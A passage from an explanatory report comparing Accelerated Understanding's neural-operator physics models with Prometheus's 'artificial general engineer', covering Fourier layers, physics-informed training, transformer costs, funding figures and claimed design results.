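The couple conclude that one general model could speed up work in many industries, and would do so better than a separate model for each.

### Simulations in place of experiments

Anandkumar compares discovery to searching for a needle in a haystack, and says an AI that only proposes ideas makes the haystack bigger. If a laboratory can build and test 50 designs a year, and one candidate in a hundred is good, it will find a good design about once every two years by picking at random, whether it has a thousand candidates or a million. More candidates help only if the laboratory has an easy way to tell which ones are worth building.

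Her example of the problem is an announcement that AI had found 2.2 million new material structures. Experiments later showed that many didn't work as predicted. Language models have done better in mathematics, where programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so a wrong guess does little harm. An accurate simulator would limit the harm from wrong guesses in engineering too, although, unlike Lean, it would give an estimate rather than a definite answer.

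The catheter that Anandkumar's team designed, described in Business Standard, shows how simulation can replace experiments. Bacteria can swim upstream through a catheter into the body. The team hoped to stop them with triangular shapes inside the tube, but the effect of such shapes on the flow is hard to work out. They simulated different versions and 3D-printed only the best. Anandkumar said the final experiment showed a hundredfold reduction in bacterial contamination.

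But engineers have used solvers to simulate chips, aircraft and bridges for decades, so a learned simulator would mostly replace solver runs there, and its main advantage would be speed. It could make more difference where solvers are too slow to use at all. Schrödinger's equation governs how electrons behave, and Anandkumar writes that current methods would need longer than the age of the universe to solve it exactly for a molecule with about a hundred electrons. However, a solver that slow can't produce training data, so a network would have to learn from approximate calculations, smaller molecules or measurements. Where nobody knows the right equations, as with most side effects of a new drug, researchers will still need experiments.

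A simulator can also show which way to change a design, which Anandkumar calls "directional feedback". A neural network is differentiable, meaning software can calculate how a small change in any input would affect the output. An engineer with a thousand adjustable positions in a chip layout could run a solver a thousand times, shifting one position slightly each time, to learn which moves lower the peak temperature. With a neural network, software can calculate all thousand effects using roughly as much computation as a few predictions. The engineer then makes the most helpful small changes and repeats the calculation.

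Some solvers can also do this with the adjoint method, but that takes a lot of extra programming. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network doesn't need the adjoint method.

Such a search is a harder test of a simulator than ordinary prediction. It tends to favour layouts that the network wrongly predicts will stay cool, because their predicted results are better than those of any layout that really does. A network with a small average error can still lead an engineer to a bad design. NVIDIA's *AI-Aided Engineering*, the web page of a research group that also works on neural operators, calls for testing the resulting designs as well as the predictions.

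### What different kinds of physics have in common

The case for a single model depends on how much a network can learn about one kind of physics from another. Sometimes the equations are identical. Among the test problems that Li and colleagues chose was

$$-\nabla\cdot(a\,\nabla u) = f$$

They noted that it describes the pressure of fluid underground, the deformation of elastic materials and the electric potential in a conductor. It also describes the temperature in a chip once the temperature has stopped changing. For heat, water and electricity, the symbols have these meanings:

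| | *u* | *a* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in a chip | Temperature | How well the material conducts heat | Heating by the transistors |
| Water in rock | Pressure | How easily water passes through the rock | Water pumped in |
| Electricity in a conductor | Electric potential | How well the material conducts electricity | Current supplied |

A network that has learned to calculate *u* from *a* and *f* for chips can apply some of what it learned to underground rock. That would help a company whose first two markets are semiconductors and energy. The network would still need some examples of rock, because chips have straight edges and a few well-known materials, while rock has irregular layers that nobody has fully mapped.

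Most fields have less in common than this. According to Summify, the founders also mentioned energy conservation and causality as principles that a model can learn across fields. Air flowing over a wing and heat spreading through silicon both conserve energy, but that fact alone isn't enough to predict much about either. The founders said a single model trained on several fields did better than separate models of the same size, but they haven't published the comparison.

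More ambitiously, Anandkumar expects a foundation model for physics to develop the ability to combine physical processes it has learned separately. This is a prediction by analogy with language, in which people build sentences from familiar words. In a working chip, for example, current heats the silicon, the heat makes it expand and a coolant carries some of the heat away. A model that had learned about electricity, heat, elasticity and flow separately might be able to simulate all of them together, with few examples of the full combination.

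Even if experiments are the bottleneck and simulation can replace many of them, the simulator may not need to be general. A chip maker could run its own solver and train a network for chips alone. A general model has a clear advantage only if learning other physics makes it better at chips or means it needs much less chip data. In that case, fields with few measurements, such as geothermal energy, would gain the most.

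### How a Fourier neural operator works

Dastin describes Accelerated Understanding's design as a more generally capable form of neural operator, but the company hasn't published it. The best public guide to how the design might work is the Fourier neural operator, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020.

Their network starts with one or more numbers at each grid location, such as the temperature. A small neural network turns these into a longer list, with 32 or 64 entries in most of their experiments. Each position in the list is called a channel and has a value at every location, as each colour in a photograph does. The data then pass through four Fourier layers, and another small network turns the final list at each location into the prediction.

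If *v* is the set of channels entering a Fourier layer, the layer calculates

$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma\Big(W\,v(x) + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R\cdot\mathcal{F}(v)\big)(x)\Big)$$

It does so in five steps:

1. The Fourier transform, *F*, rewrites each channel as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad patterns and high ones describe fine detail.
2. The layer keeps only the lowest frequencies and multiplies them by learned weights, *R*. These weights also mix the channels with one another.
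3. The inverse transform turns the result back into values at each grid location.
4. The layer adds a pointwise term, *W v(x)*, which depends only on the old channel values at the same location. This preserves some of the fine detail that the transform left out.
5. A nonlinearity, *σ*, changes each value by a fixed rule. The original network replaced every negative number with zero.

Li and colleagues kept 16 frequencies for one-dimensional problems and 12 in each direction for two-dimensional ones. With 16 frequencies and 64 channels, *R* contains 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 weights per layer. This number doesn't depend on the grid, so the same network can run on a coarse grid or a fine one.

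#### The heat equation

Heat provides the simplest example of why frequencies are useful. Consider a thin metal ring with a circumference of 2π and no source of heat. For this ring, the heat equation from the chip example reduces to

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \alpha\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2}$$

where *α*, the diffusivity, measures how fast differences in temperature even out. If the temperature forms a wave, sin(*kx*), with *k* peaks around the ring, its second derivative is −*k*² sin(*kx*). The wave keeps its shape and shrinks at a rate of *αk*². After time *t*, its height is

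$$e^{-\alpha k^2 t}$$

times what it was at the start. Fine ripples disappear quickly because their hot and cold parts are close together. With *α* = 0.1 and *t* = 1, a temperature pattern made of three waves changes as follows:

| Frequency *k* | Starting height | Multiplier | Height after time 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.905 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.670 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.407 | 0.41 |

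A Fourier layer can store these multipliers as its weights, and for this problem it needs neither the pointwise term nor the nonlinearity. Training finds the multipliers from examples. If a wave of frequency 2 repeatedly enters the solver with a height of 2 and comes out with a height of 1.34, training will push the weight for that frequency towards 0.670.

The multipliers are the same whether the grid has 64 points or 1,024. Both grids are fine enough for the transform to recover the starting heights of 3, 2 and 1 exactly. To reach time 1, the simplest kind of solver needs 21 time steps on the coarser grid and about 5,300 on the finer one, while the Fourier layer needs only one step on either.

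In this case a network can drop the high frequencies without visible error, because a wave of frequency 12 would shrink to less than a millionth of its original height. But a sound wave with no friction keeps its full strength whatever its frequency, so a network trained only on heat would wrongly smooth out its fine ripples. A general model has to detect which physics applies and use different weights, or different combinations of them, so common principles such as energy conservation are of limited help.

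#### Nonlinearity, edges and uneven grids

In a real chip, unlike in the ring, silicon conducts heat less well as it gets hotter, so the waves no longer shrink independently and a single multiplier for each is not enough. The nonlinearity in each layer lets the network represent such effects because it makes frequencies interact. For example, squaring a wave of frequency 20 creates one of frequency 40. This also lets the network produce finer detail than the frequencies kept in the second step can represent.

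Nonlinearities can also cause errors by creating frequencies too high for the grid to represent. On a grid with 64 points around the ring, a wave of frequency 40 has the same values as a wave of frequency 24, so the network would treat fine detail as part of a broader pattern. This error is called aliasing. A grid with 1,024 points represents the same wave correctly, so the network may give different answers on the two grids.

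*Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar, 2025), a practical guide, warns that keeping too many frequencies makes aliasing worse, while keeping too few makes predictions too smooth. It attributes many disappointing published results to poor choices of this kind. That may be fair, but a company whose customers bring many different problems can't have experts adjust the network for each one.

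Unlike a ring, a chip also has edges. The Fourier transform treats the material as if it repeated endlessly, so the chip's right edge in effect touches its left. If one edge is at 90°C and the other at 40°C, this creates a sudden jump that isn't in the real chip. Duruisseaux and colleagues write that adding a margin around the data often solves this. When the network needs accurate derivatives near the edges, they recommend extending the data smoothly so that the two sides meet.

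The fast Fourier transform also requires evenly spaced points, so it doesn't work directly on a grid that is finer near a chip's hot spots. Researchers can put layers before and after the Fourier layers to convert between grids, but this adds computation and another possible source of error.

### Training on solver results and on the equations

Li and colleagues usually trained their 2020 network on 1,000 examples produced by a solver, but they needed 10,000 for one of their turbulent flows. They noted that for harder equations, even a few examples could take a lot of computation to produce. A company that wants to cover many fields will therefore have trouble producing enough solver runs for all of them.

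Duruisseaux and colleagues point out that the network also learns the solver's errors. If a coarse solver predicts slightly too low a temperature for every hot spot in a chip, a network that imitates it perfectly will do the same.

#### The physics-informed loss

One way to reduce both problems is to train the network on the equations as well. The loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. For the ring, a physics-informed loss might be

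$$L = \operatorname{mean}\big(T_{\text{pred}} - T_{\text{solver}}\big)^2 + \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial T_{\text{pred}}}{\partial t} - \alpha\frac{\partial^2 T_{\text{pred}}}{\partial x^2}\right)^2$$

The first term is the data error, or how far the network's prediction is from the solver's result. The second is a penalty for violating the heat equation, and it is zero for a perfect solution. The weight *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

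If the network predicts that the wave of frequency 2 shrinks at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the two sides of the equation differ by a tenth of the wave's height at that moment. Training can use this difference to correct the network without another solver run.

According to Summify, the founders consider this feedback much denser than human ratings of a language model's answers, because the equation gives an error at every location and moment, while a rating is one judgement on a whole answer. The comparison is a little unfair, since language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which also gives feedback at every step. But the equation can check predictions for cases that no solver has run, and language models have no equivalent check for most of what they write.

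A network that predicted a temperature of zero everywhere at all times would satisfy the heat equation on the ring, so the loss also has to penalise departures from the starting temperatures and from the conditions at any edges. Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, warn that the balance between these terms is crucial.

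Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations*, used the penalty to add detail missing from the solver data. A 64-point grid contains no information about frequencies above 32, but the network can still make predictions on a finer grid, where the training procedure can check them against the equation. This let them combine coarse solver runs, which take less computation, with a penalty on a much finer grid. When they needed a more accurate answer for a particular case, they trained the network a little more on that case using only the equation, which gave up some of the speed.

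An older method, the physics-informed neural network, trains a new network on the equations for each problem. Anandkumar writes that this training often fails for processes that change over time and, when it works, is typically no faster than a solver. Summify uses this older name for the company's method, but the founders described a model that learns from both solver data and the equations, so they probably meant the newer approach.

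Some researchers have tried to train a network that can handle many cases without using solver data. Roy, Kevrekidis and Bahmani (2025), in *A Physics-informed Multi-resolution Neural Operator*, trained one on the equations alone, with inputs on grids of different resolutions, and tested it on several numerical examples. The method would be very useful for a general model if it worked on industrial problems.

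Another reason Anandkumar uses the equations is that invention means going beyond known examples. She argues that AI trained only on data tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar cases, and that some of its early scientific successes came from luck or from cases close to the training data. Penalizing the network for violating an equation can push it towards physically possible answers in unfamiliar cases, as long as the equation is right. If the equation leaves something out, such as the poor contact between a chip and its cooler, a prediction can satisfy it perfectly and still be several degrees wrong. Measurements can correct such errors, and Anandkumar wants her models to learn from them too.

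#### From easy problems to hard ones

A curriculum is a planned order for training examples, usually from easy to hard. Summify reports that the founders begin training with simpler equations and coarser grids. For heat, a model might first learn how heat spreads from one hot spot through a uniform block, then through a full chip layout, then through a chip with coolant flowing over it.

In the chip example, one simulation on the finer grid costs as much as 100,000 on the coarse grid. Anandkumar describes training a neural operator first on plentiful coarse data, then on a few fine simulations together with the equations. The network learns broad patterns from the coarse data and needs the fine simulations mainly for details.

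This works best when the coarse simulations are roughly right. If a grid is too coarse to show an important process, such as the small eddies that make air separate from a wing, the model may learn the wrong broad pattern and have to unlearn it. Berner and colleagues note that at least some of the training data must be fine enough to capture the physics.

Engineers could instead keep a coarse solver and train a network only to correct it. Anandkumar reports that her group proved this takes more data than replacing the solver, even though the solver already contains much of the physics. The network's input comes only from the coarse grid, where different fine patterns can look the same, so the input often doesn't determine the right correction. She concludes that replacing the solver is better. But a company that already trusts its solver might still prefer a correction, because it could compare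 the corrected result with the original.

### Whether transformers could do the same work

The company's largest test, with 5 trillion data points, offers a way to check Anandkumar's claim to Latent Space that all the world's computing power could not run a transformer at industrial scale. A transformer that compared every data point with every other would need

$$(5\times10^{12})^2 = 2.5\times10^{25}$$

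comparisons in each layer. The fast Fourier transform gets its saving by splitting a grid repeatedly into smaller parts and reusing the results. As *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), a survey, explains, its work grows in proportion to *N* log *N* instead of *N*². For 5 trillion points this is

$$5\times10^{12}\times\log_2(5\times10^{12}) \approx 2\times10^{14}$$

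steps, or about a hundred billion times fewer. The transform still connects every location with every other, because changing the height of one wave changes the values across the whole grid.

If each data point has 64 channels, the transformer needs about 256 multiplications and additions to compare two points and use the result. A million accelerators, each doing a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of these operations a second, would need 74 days for a single layer. The world could probably just about manage one prediction, but training takes many thousands, so for practical purposes she is right about this kind of transformer.

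#### Patches and cheaper attention

Grouping neighbouring points into patches greatly reduces the number of comparisons. The table shows by how much for 5 trillion data points in four dimensions and several sizes of patch:

| Points along each side | Data points per patch | Number of patches | Comparisons per layer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 5 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 | 4,096 | 1.2 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
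| 16 | 65,536 | 76 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 1,048,576 | 4.8 million | 2.3 × 10¹³ |

With the largest patches, the transformer makes fewer comparisons than the Fourier transform takes steps, but each comparison takes more computation because the transformer represents each patch as a long list of numbers. A list of about 4,000 numbers can hold all the data in a patch with 8 points on each side. For the largest patches, a list of that length would have to summarise a million data points and would lose fine detail unless the data were very smooth.

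With the smaller patches, a transformer could handle data of this size without this loss, but it would need much more computation. Comparing two lists of 4,096 numbers and using the result takes about 16,000 operations, so each layer needs about 2.4 × 10²² operations. Two thousand accelerators running at full speed would take nearly three and a half hours per layer. The arithmetic in the Fourier transforms would take about a second on the same accelerators, although moving the data between them would take longer.

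Designers can also change attention, the operation in which a transformer compares its pieces. Berner and colleagues list versions whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of pieces. These versions avoid comparing every pair directly, which can make them less precise. Another version treats each physical quantity as a piece. With pressure, temperature and three components of wind, it would make only 25 comparisons, whatever the size of the grid, and other parts of the network would have to connect distant places.

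Berner and colleagues also warn that each patch needs enough points to represent what is happening inside it, and that the predictions may jump where two patches meet. In a heat simulation, such a jump in temperature would be a serious error, because the equation would imply a huge flow of heat across the border.

#### The Fourier layer's own compromise

The Fourier neural operator also saves computation by giving up some detail. A grid of 5 trillion points has about 1,500 in each of its four dimensions. If the network keeps 12 frequencies in each direction, as Li and colleagues did in two dimensions, the shortest wave it keeps is 125 points long. The pointwise term retains finer detail but processes each point separately, so neither it nor the Fourier term can directly carry the effect of a small eddy to the points beside it.

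On the 64-point grids that Li and colleagues used for fluids, the shortest wave the network kept was about five points long. To keep waves that short, in grid points, on the larger grid, the network would need about 280 frequencies in each direction. With 32 channels, each layer would then have more than 6 trillion weights. The founders say their whole model has up to a trillion parameters, so it can't simply be a larger version of the 2020 network. It may keep fewer frequencies, compress the weights or use separate layers for nearby detail. Berner and colleagues describe published versions of all three.

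So even if the company's model takes in every data point without patches, it may not use all the detail in them. Both designs have to save computation somewhere. Which way of saving it does less harm depends on the problem, and the computation needed to compare every pair of points isn't enough to decide between them.

### Converting existing networks into neural operators

Besides objecting to the cost of transformers, Anandkumar criticises them and other standard networks in her essay for assuming a fixed size of input and output. She still lists a "Transformer Neural Operator" among the designs that work at any resolution, because researchers can convert a standard network into a neural operator. Her group has published a general method for doing so.

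She and colleagues at Caltech and Nvidia published this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Caltech describes it in *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems*. They first ask what calculation a network would perform if its data were a continuous function instead of values on a grid. They then rewrite each layer so that its output approaches that calculation as the grid gets finer.

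Convolution, the basic operation in many image models, shows why this is necessary. A convolutional layer combines the value at each grid point with those of its neighbours. If it includes three points on each side and the points are 0.1 millimetres apart, it covers 0.3 millimetres in each direction. On a grid ten times finer, it covers only 0.03 millimetres, so the same weights represent a different physical process. The neural-operator version fixes the distance in millimetres and includes every grid point within that distance.

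Uneven grids need another correction. Suppose an engineer puts 90 of a chip's 100 grid points in the hottest tenth of its area, where the temperature is 100°C, and the other ten in the rest, where it is 50°C. A simple average of the points gives 95°C, but the true average over the chip is 55°C. The conversion method weights each point by the area it represents, which gives the correct average and keeps it stable when the engineer adds points.

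Attention needs little change. In a standard transformer, each piece takes a weighted average of information from all the others, and the conversion multiplies each contribution by the area or volume it represents. On an evenly spaced grid, these factors are equal and cancel out, leaving the standard attention formula, as Berner and colleagues note. The network also has to receive each point's physical coordinates instead of its place in a sequence. With these changes, a transformer that treats every point as a piece is a neural operator.

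Patches need more work, because a patch with 8 points on each side covers a smaller region when the grid gets finer. The designer can fix the physical size of each patch and use a small neural operator to summarise however many points it contains. The amount of computation for attention then depends on the number of patches and stays the same as the grid gets finer, though summarising each patch takes longer.

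The team tested the method on simulated fluids. According to Caltech, neural operators trained on 128 × 128 grids stayed accurate on 64 × 64 and 256 × 256 grids, while conventional networks generally got worse. This supports the claim that the conversion matters, but the company's test was about 76 million times larger than the largest of these grids, which has 65,536 points.

Transformers and neural operators are less distinct than the company suggests in its publicity. A neural operator has to give consistent results as its grid gets finer, and several kinds of network can do that, including some that use attention, as transformers do.

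Her competitors can also use the published methods. Kamyar Azizzadenesheli now works at Prometheus. He co-wrote the 2020 Fourier paper, the 2021 work on physics-informed training and the work on the conversion method.

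## The engineering-first case: Prometheus

Azizzadenesheli's employer also simulates physics with neural networks, but as one part of a system for designing and making products. Bezos and Bajaj explained why in interviews on 11 June 2026, when they announced the Series B, and again on 17 November at a conference the news company Semafor held in Menlo Park, California.

### Growth and funding

Foresite Labs incubated Project Prometheus in 2024 under the name FL2024-008 INC, according to 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, a report on the Semafor talk for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark. Bezos put in seed money late that year. In November 2025 the New York Times revealed that the company had $6.2 billion in funding, partly from Bezos. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again*, relayed the news for Fortune but could not say when the company had started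 or where its offices would be.

In the same month, Prometheus bought General Agents, a laboratory whose AI can operate a computer. Kyle Kosic, who co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI and led construction of its Colossus supercomputer, joined in early 2026 to run the computing. 宇航猿 also lists researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and engineers from aerospace, chemistry and energy, and from Red Bull's Formula 1 technology group. The company has offices in San Francisco, London and Zurich, and its staff grew from about 150 in June to about 250 in November. In August it rented about 9,300 square metres of a former steel site in West Oakland because of the site's heavy-duty power supply.

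The Series B seems to have come together over several months. In March 2026 the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reported talks to raise up to $6 billion. The research firm Sacra describes a $10 billion round that closed in April at a valuation of about $38 billion, with JPMorgan and BlackRock taking part. In June the founders announced $12 billion at $41 billion, and Axios also named Goldman Sachs, DST Global, Arch Venture Partners and Bezos as investors. Without the new money, the valuations were about $28 billion in April and $29 billion in June, so these were probably two stages of one round.

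Reports of the total also conflict. The $6.2 billion and $12 billion rounds add up to $18.2 billion, but 宇航猿 reports that Bezos said on stage that the total was about $14.5 billion. The same article says the $12 billion included some earlier funding commitments. If $3.7 billion of the first round was counted again in the second, the totals match. No published accounts confirm this, but $14.5 billion is the better estimate because adding up the announcements can count the same money twice. On that figure, Prometheus raised about seven times, rather than nine times, what the offer letter to Anandkumar and Jenik had projected, and investors with the usual preferred shares would have first claim on $14.5 billion in a sale.

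This is about $58 million per employee, far more than salaries could use up. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects* that most of the Series B will reportedly go to computing infrastructure. Bezos named creating training data as a second large expense in a June television interview, transcribed in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026).

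### Why a better jet engine takes ten years

Bezos told Axios that asking a manufacturer for the same jet engine with 10% more thrust could mean a ten-year programme. An engine produces thrust by throwing air backwards, and the simplest way to get 10% more is to move 10% more air. The fan then has to be about 5% wider, because its area grows with the square of its width. If it turns at the same speed, its tips move faster, which puts more strain on the blades. The casing has to be strong enough to contain a heavier blade if one breaks off, and the turbine that drives the fan has to deliver more power, which usually means running hotter. The engine gets heavier and may no longer fit under the wing.

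Bajaj told CNBC that after engineers design something, they have to prove that it works, usually by building prototypes for years, and that manufacturing involves many hundreds of thousands of processes. Prometheus wants one AI system, which it calls an artificial general engineer, to handle everything from the first design to the factory. Bezos hopes it will make the whole cycle at least ten times faster.

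The best argument for such a broad aim is a piece of arithmetic that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If an AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, a ten-year programme takes

$$10\times\left(1-p+\frac{p}{s}\right)\text{ years}$$

Suppose the AI makes its part of the work a thousand times faster:

| Share of the programme that the AI speeds up | New length of the programme |
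|---:|---:|
| 30% | 7.0 years |
| 60% | 4.0 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year |

A perfect simulator that helps with only 30% of a ten-year programme saves three years. To save nine, the AI has to speed up almost everything, including dull work such as planning how to hold a part while a machine cuts it. Bezos also told Hoffman that a job for 100 engineers over ten years might become a job for ten engineers over one year. This target is even harder, because it would cut the labour from 1,000 engineer-years to 10, so the AI would have to do nearly all the work.

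Anandkumar could answer that simulation covers more of the programme than it seems to, because accurate predictions would also replace many prototypes. That might move an engine maker from the first row of the table to the second. Neither company can easily remove the tests that regulators require, in which engineers fire birds into a running engine and deliberately break off a fan blade at full speed. 宇航猿 makes the same objection to Prometheus, that more computing won't get a product past aviation or drug regulators. Developing an engine in one year would require both a very good AI and regulators who accept simulations in place of some of these tests.

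### Gymnasts and toaster ovens

Bezos has made two arguments about what engineers know, the first aimed at language models. When CNBC's interviewer asked why a large language model couldn't learn to do the same work, he said he could read a thousand books on gymnastics and still not be a good gymnast. Bajaj added that people don't build a bridge or a jet engine through words alone, but also work with shapes, assemblies, and forces that vary in three dimensions and over time.

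Gymnastics is a slightly unfair comparison, because a gymnast needs muscles and balance while a designer mostly produces drawings and specifications. Engineers also learn a lot from textbooks, standards and old reports. The argument is more convincing if it is about practice. Bezos agreed that language models are very good at writing programs, and one reason is that a computer can run a program immediately and show whether it works. A model that designs a valve gets no such feedback unless someone builds or simulates the valve. But an ordinary language model could practise too if its developers connected it to a solver. Prometheus may be planning something similar, since it bought General Agents for software that can operate other programs.

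Bezos made the second argument in the Semafor talk. According to 宇航猿, he said that if six of the greatest physicists, including Newton, Einstein and Maxwell, were shut in a room and told to make a toaster oven, they would probably have no idea how. Understanding Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism wouldn't help them, he said, because theoretical physics and engineering work at completely different levels of detail. 宇航猿's report is in Chinese, so Bezos's English wording may have been slightly different.

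There is a good deal of truth in this. A toaster oven that draws 1,200 watts from a 120-volt socket needs a heating element with a resistance of

$$R=\frac{V^2}{P}=\frac{120^2}{1200}=12\text{ ohms}$$

Maxwell could have worked that out quickly. The formula doesn't show which alloy will survive thousands of heatings, how to support the wire as it expands, or how to fit the door on an assembly line for a few cents. Physicists who knew only the theory would have to learn all this by trial and error.

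Newton and Einstein are less suitable examples because both also did engineering work. Newton cast and polished the mirror of his own reflecting telescope, and Einstein patented a refrigerator with the physicist Leo Szilard in 1930. Bezos could reply that nobody ever sold Einstein's refrigerator to households, which would support his argument.

Three months before the Semafor talk, Anandkumar made her case to Dastin for a single physics model. Her company believes that a better grasp of physics would let chip designers choose materials and control temperatures with less trial and error in the lab.

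One reply to the toaster argument is that much of what Bezos calls engineering detail is physics that a person can't calculate by hand. Whether the wire sags, the glass cracks or the handle burns someone depends on the heat and forces in that particular oven. Six physicists with a fast, accurate simulator could test ten thousand oven designs before building one. Universities also teach engineers physics before design, which is roughly the order Anandkumar recommends for AI.

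But a simulator predicts only what someone sets it up to predict. It can predict how hot a handle will get without showing that a cheaper handle exists, that the factory has no machine to make this one, or that customers want a bigger door. The toaster argument is a good reason to think that making a product takes more than physics, but a much weaker reason to think that an AI should learn physics later or less thoroughly.

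Prometheus's engineering-first approach still involves physics. Bezos told CNBC that to build things faster, engineers need to simulate all of the physics, and even the manufacturing processes, on a computer. 宇航猿 describes the company's technology as learned simulators joined to a single model for several kinds of physics, with design software and AI agents on top. Deutscher notes that AI engineering tools already use neural operators to speed up simulation. Bezos also denied on CNBC that the company was building robots or world models, which predict how a scene or environment will change.

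The companies therefore differ more in how much of the engineer's job they want to take on than in their simulators. Accelerated Understanding can sell a prediction to a chip maker and leave the design to the chip maker's staff. Prometheus has to get the prediction right and then produce a design that a factory can make.

### Designs in 12 hours

At the Semafor talk, Bezos gave the first figures for what the system can do. 宇航猿 reports that the system finished designs for analogue chips, radio equipment or valves within 12 hours, work that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. *Such A Funny Idea* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives the same 12 hours and the same team size for analogue chips and radios.

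That is 365 to 550 times faster in calendar time, and it replaces 60 to 180 engineer-months of work. If the figures hold for ordinary industrial projects, the improvement would be much greater than the tenfold one Bezos promised in June.

Accounts of the talk disagree on what the system did in 12 hours. Tiarsmith and 宇航猿 write that it produced designs, while Faisal writes that it completed simulations. The difference matters because an AI that only completed simulations would leave engineers with most of the design to do. Bajaj said on stage that just setting up a physical simulation often takes days or weeks, so an AI that did it overnight would still be useful.

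By late November Prometheus had published nothing about how it measured these results. It hadn't released the designs, the specifications they had to meet, or the name of anyone outside the company who had checked them. In June, Bezos had told CNBC only that internal benchmarks showed some simulations running much faster than with traditional techniques, and that it was premature to say more. The company had no public product, announced customers or launch date.

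For an analogue chip, a convincing test would start with a written specification that limits noise, power use and size. Prometheus and an experienced team would each design a chip from it, and Prometheus would count every hour its own engineers spent preparing the problem or repairing the result. A factory would then make both chips, and an independent laboratory would measure them. Prometheus would also have to report how often its system failed, because one good design in 12 hours is much less impressive if it came after 50 bad ones.

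Even if the result is sound, it would save less time than the headline suggests. If a chip takes nine months to design and another four to make and test, a 12-hour design cuts the project from thirteen months to just over four. Many chip makers would still pay a lot to finish a project about three times as fast.

#### The Mars helicopter

The most detailed example in 宇航猿's report is an internal experiment. An engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system, in a single prompt, to design one again. It compared a four-rotor design, one with two rotors turning in opposite directions on the same axis, and a fixed-wing aircraft. It chose the two-rotor design, as NASA had, calculated dimensions such as blade width, and asked the engineer about unclear parts of the request.

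Blade width is a sensible thing to calculate. The lift of a rotor is roughly proportional to the density of the air, the area of the blades and the square of their speed. The air on Mars is about 1.6% as dense as on Earth, and gravity is 38% as strong. To lift the same machine, blade area times speed squared therefore has to be about

$$\frac{0.38}{0.016}\approx 24$$

times as large. Sound also travels more slowly on Mars, and rotors work badly when their tips get close to the speed of sound, so a designer can't get all of this from faster rotation. The blades have to be large and the machine very light.

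Reaching NASA's answer shows that the system can produce a plausible design and explain its trade-offs. But NASA has published a great deal about its helicopter, and any model trained on internet text was probably trained on some of it. The system may have reproduced the design from that material instead of working it out. A better test would be to design a flying machine for an imaginary planet, with gravity and air that nobody has designed for, especially if engineers then checked its lift with a conventional solver.

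#### Blue Origin

Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, has privately tested Prometheus's tools on two projects, according to 宇航猿. Rocket engineers have high standards, so their tests could expose errors that wouldn't show up in a demonstration. But neither company has said what the projects were or how they went. Blue Origin also isn't an independent customer, because Bezos owns it and its chief executive, David Limp, sits on Prometheus's board, as Free Press Journal reported.

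### The shortage of manufacturing data

Much of what manufacturers know has never been written down. At the Semafor talk, Bezos gave the example of precision casting, in which a foundry pours molten metal into a mould. 宇航猿 reports that experienced workers still search X-ray images for cracks, then add insulation to certain parts of the mould and try again. Many factories have no digital sensors to record what happened.

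The physics helps to explain what these workers are doing. Metal shrinks as it freezes, so a thick part of a casting needs more liquid metal to flow in while it solidifies. By a standard approximation called Chvorinov's rule, the time a part takes to freeze is

$$t=B\left(\frac{V}{A}\right)^2$$

where *V* is its volume and *A* is the surface area through which it loses heat. A plate 20 millimetres thick takes four times as long to freeze as one 10 millimetres thick. If the thick plate gets its metal through the thin one, the supply freezes too early and leaves holes. Insulation slows the cooling of the thin plate by increasing *B*.

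A solver can predict this much and could produce thousands of examples for a neural network. But *B* depends on the metal, the pouring temperature, and the mould's material and coating. A foundry has to measure it, and it can change from one day to the next. A network can learn the general pattern from simulations, but it needs data from real factories to get the numbers right.

Bajaj told Hoffman that Prometheus creates most of its data and gets the rest from other sources where it can, including test results from manufacturers that he and Bezos wouldn't name. In November he said that the company's own simulations supply training data, so it needs fewer of its customers' secrets. Anandkumar and Jenik train their model in a similar way. Manufacturers have good reason to keep the rest of their data to themselves, and according to 宇航猿, Bezos advised companies with truly unique data never to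 share it.

The number of processes makes the shortage worse. Bezos told CNBC that there are hundreds of kinds of welding and thousands of manufacturing processes, and that a complex product such as an iPhone uses many of them, so the company can't concentrate on a few. Every process has its own equivalents of *B*. 宇航猿 quotes an anonymous early researcher at Prometheus who doubted the whole aim and said there was no such thing as "one general engineer". The objection also applies to Accelerated Understanding, but less strongly, because heat follows the same equation in every factory, while welding methods have much less in common.

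### The reported plan to buy manufacturers

Buying a factory is one way to get its data. On 19 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Bezos was seeking $100 billion for a fund to buy manufacturers and bring AI into their work. Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026) relays that he had met large asset managers and travelled to the Middle East and Singapore to raise the money. According to Chen in *Amazon founder reportedly eyeing US$100B AI fund to transform manufacturing*, the fund would buy companies in fields such as semiconductors, aerospace and defence. At $100 billion, it would be more than eight times the size of the Series B.

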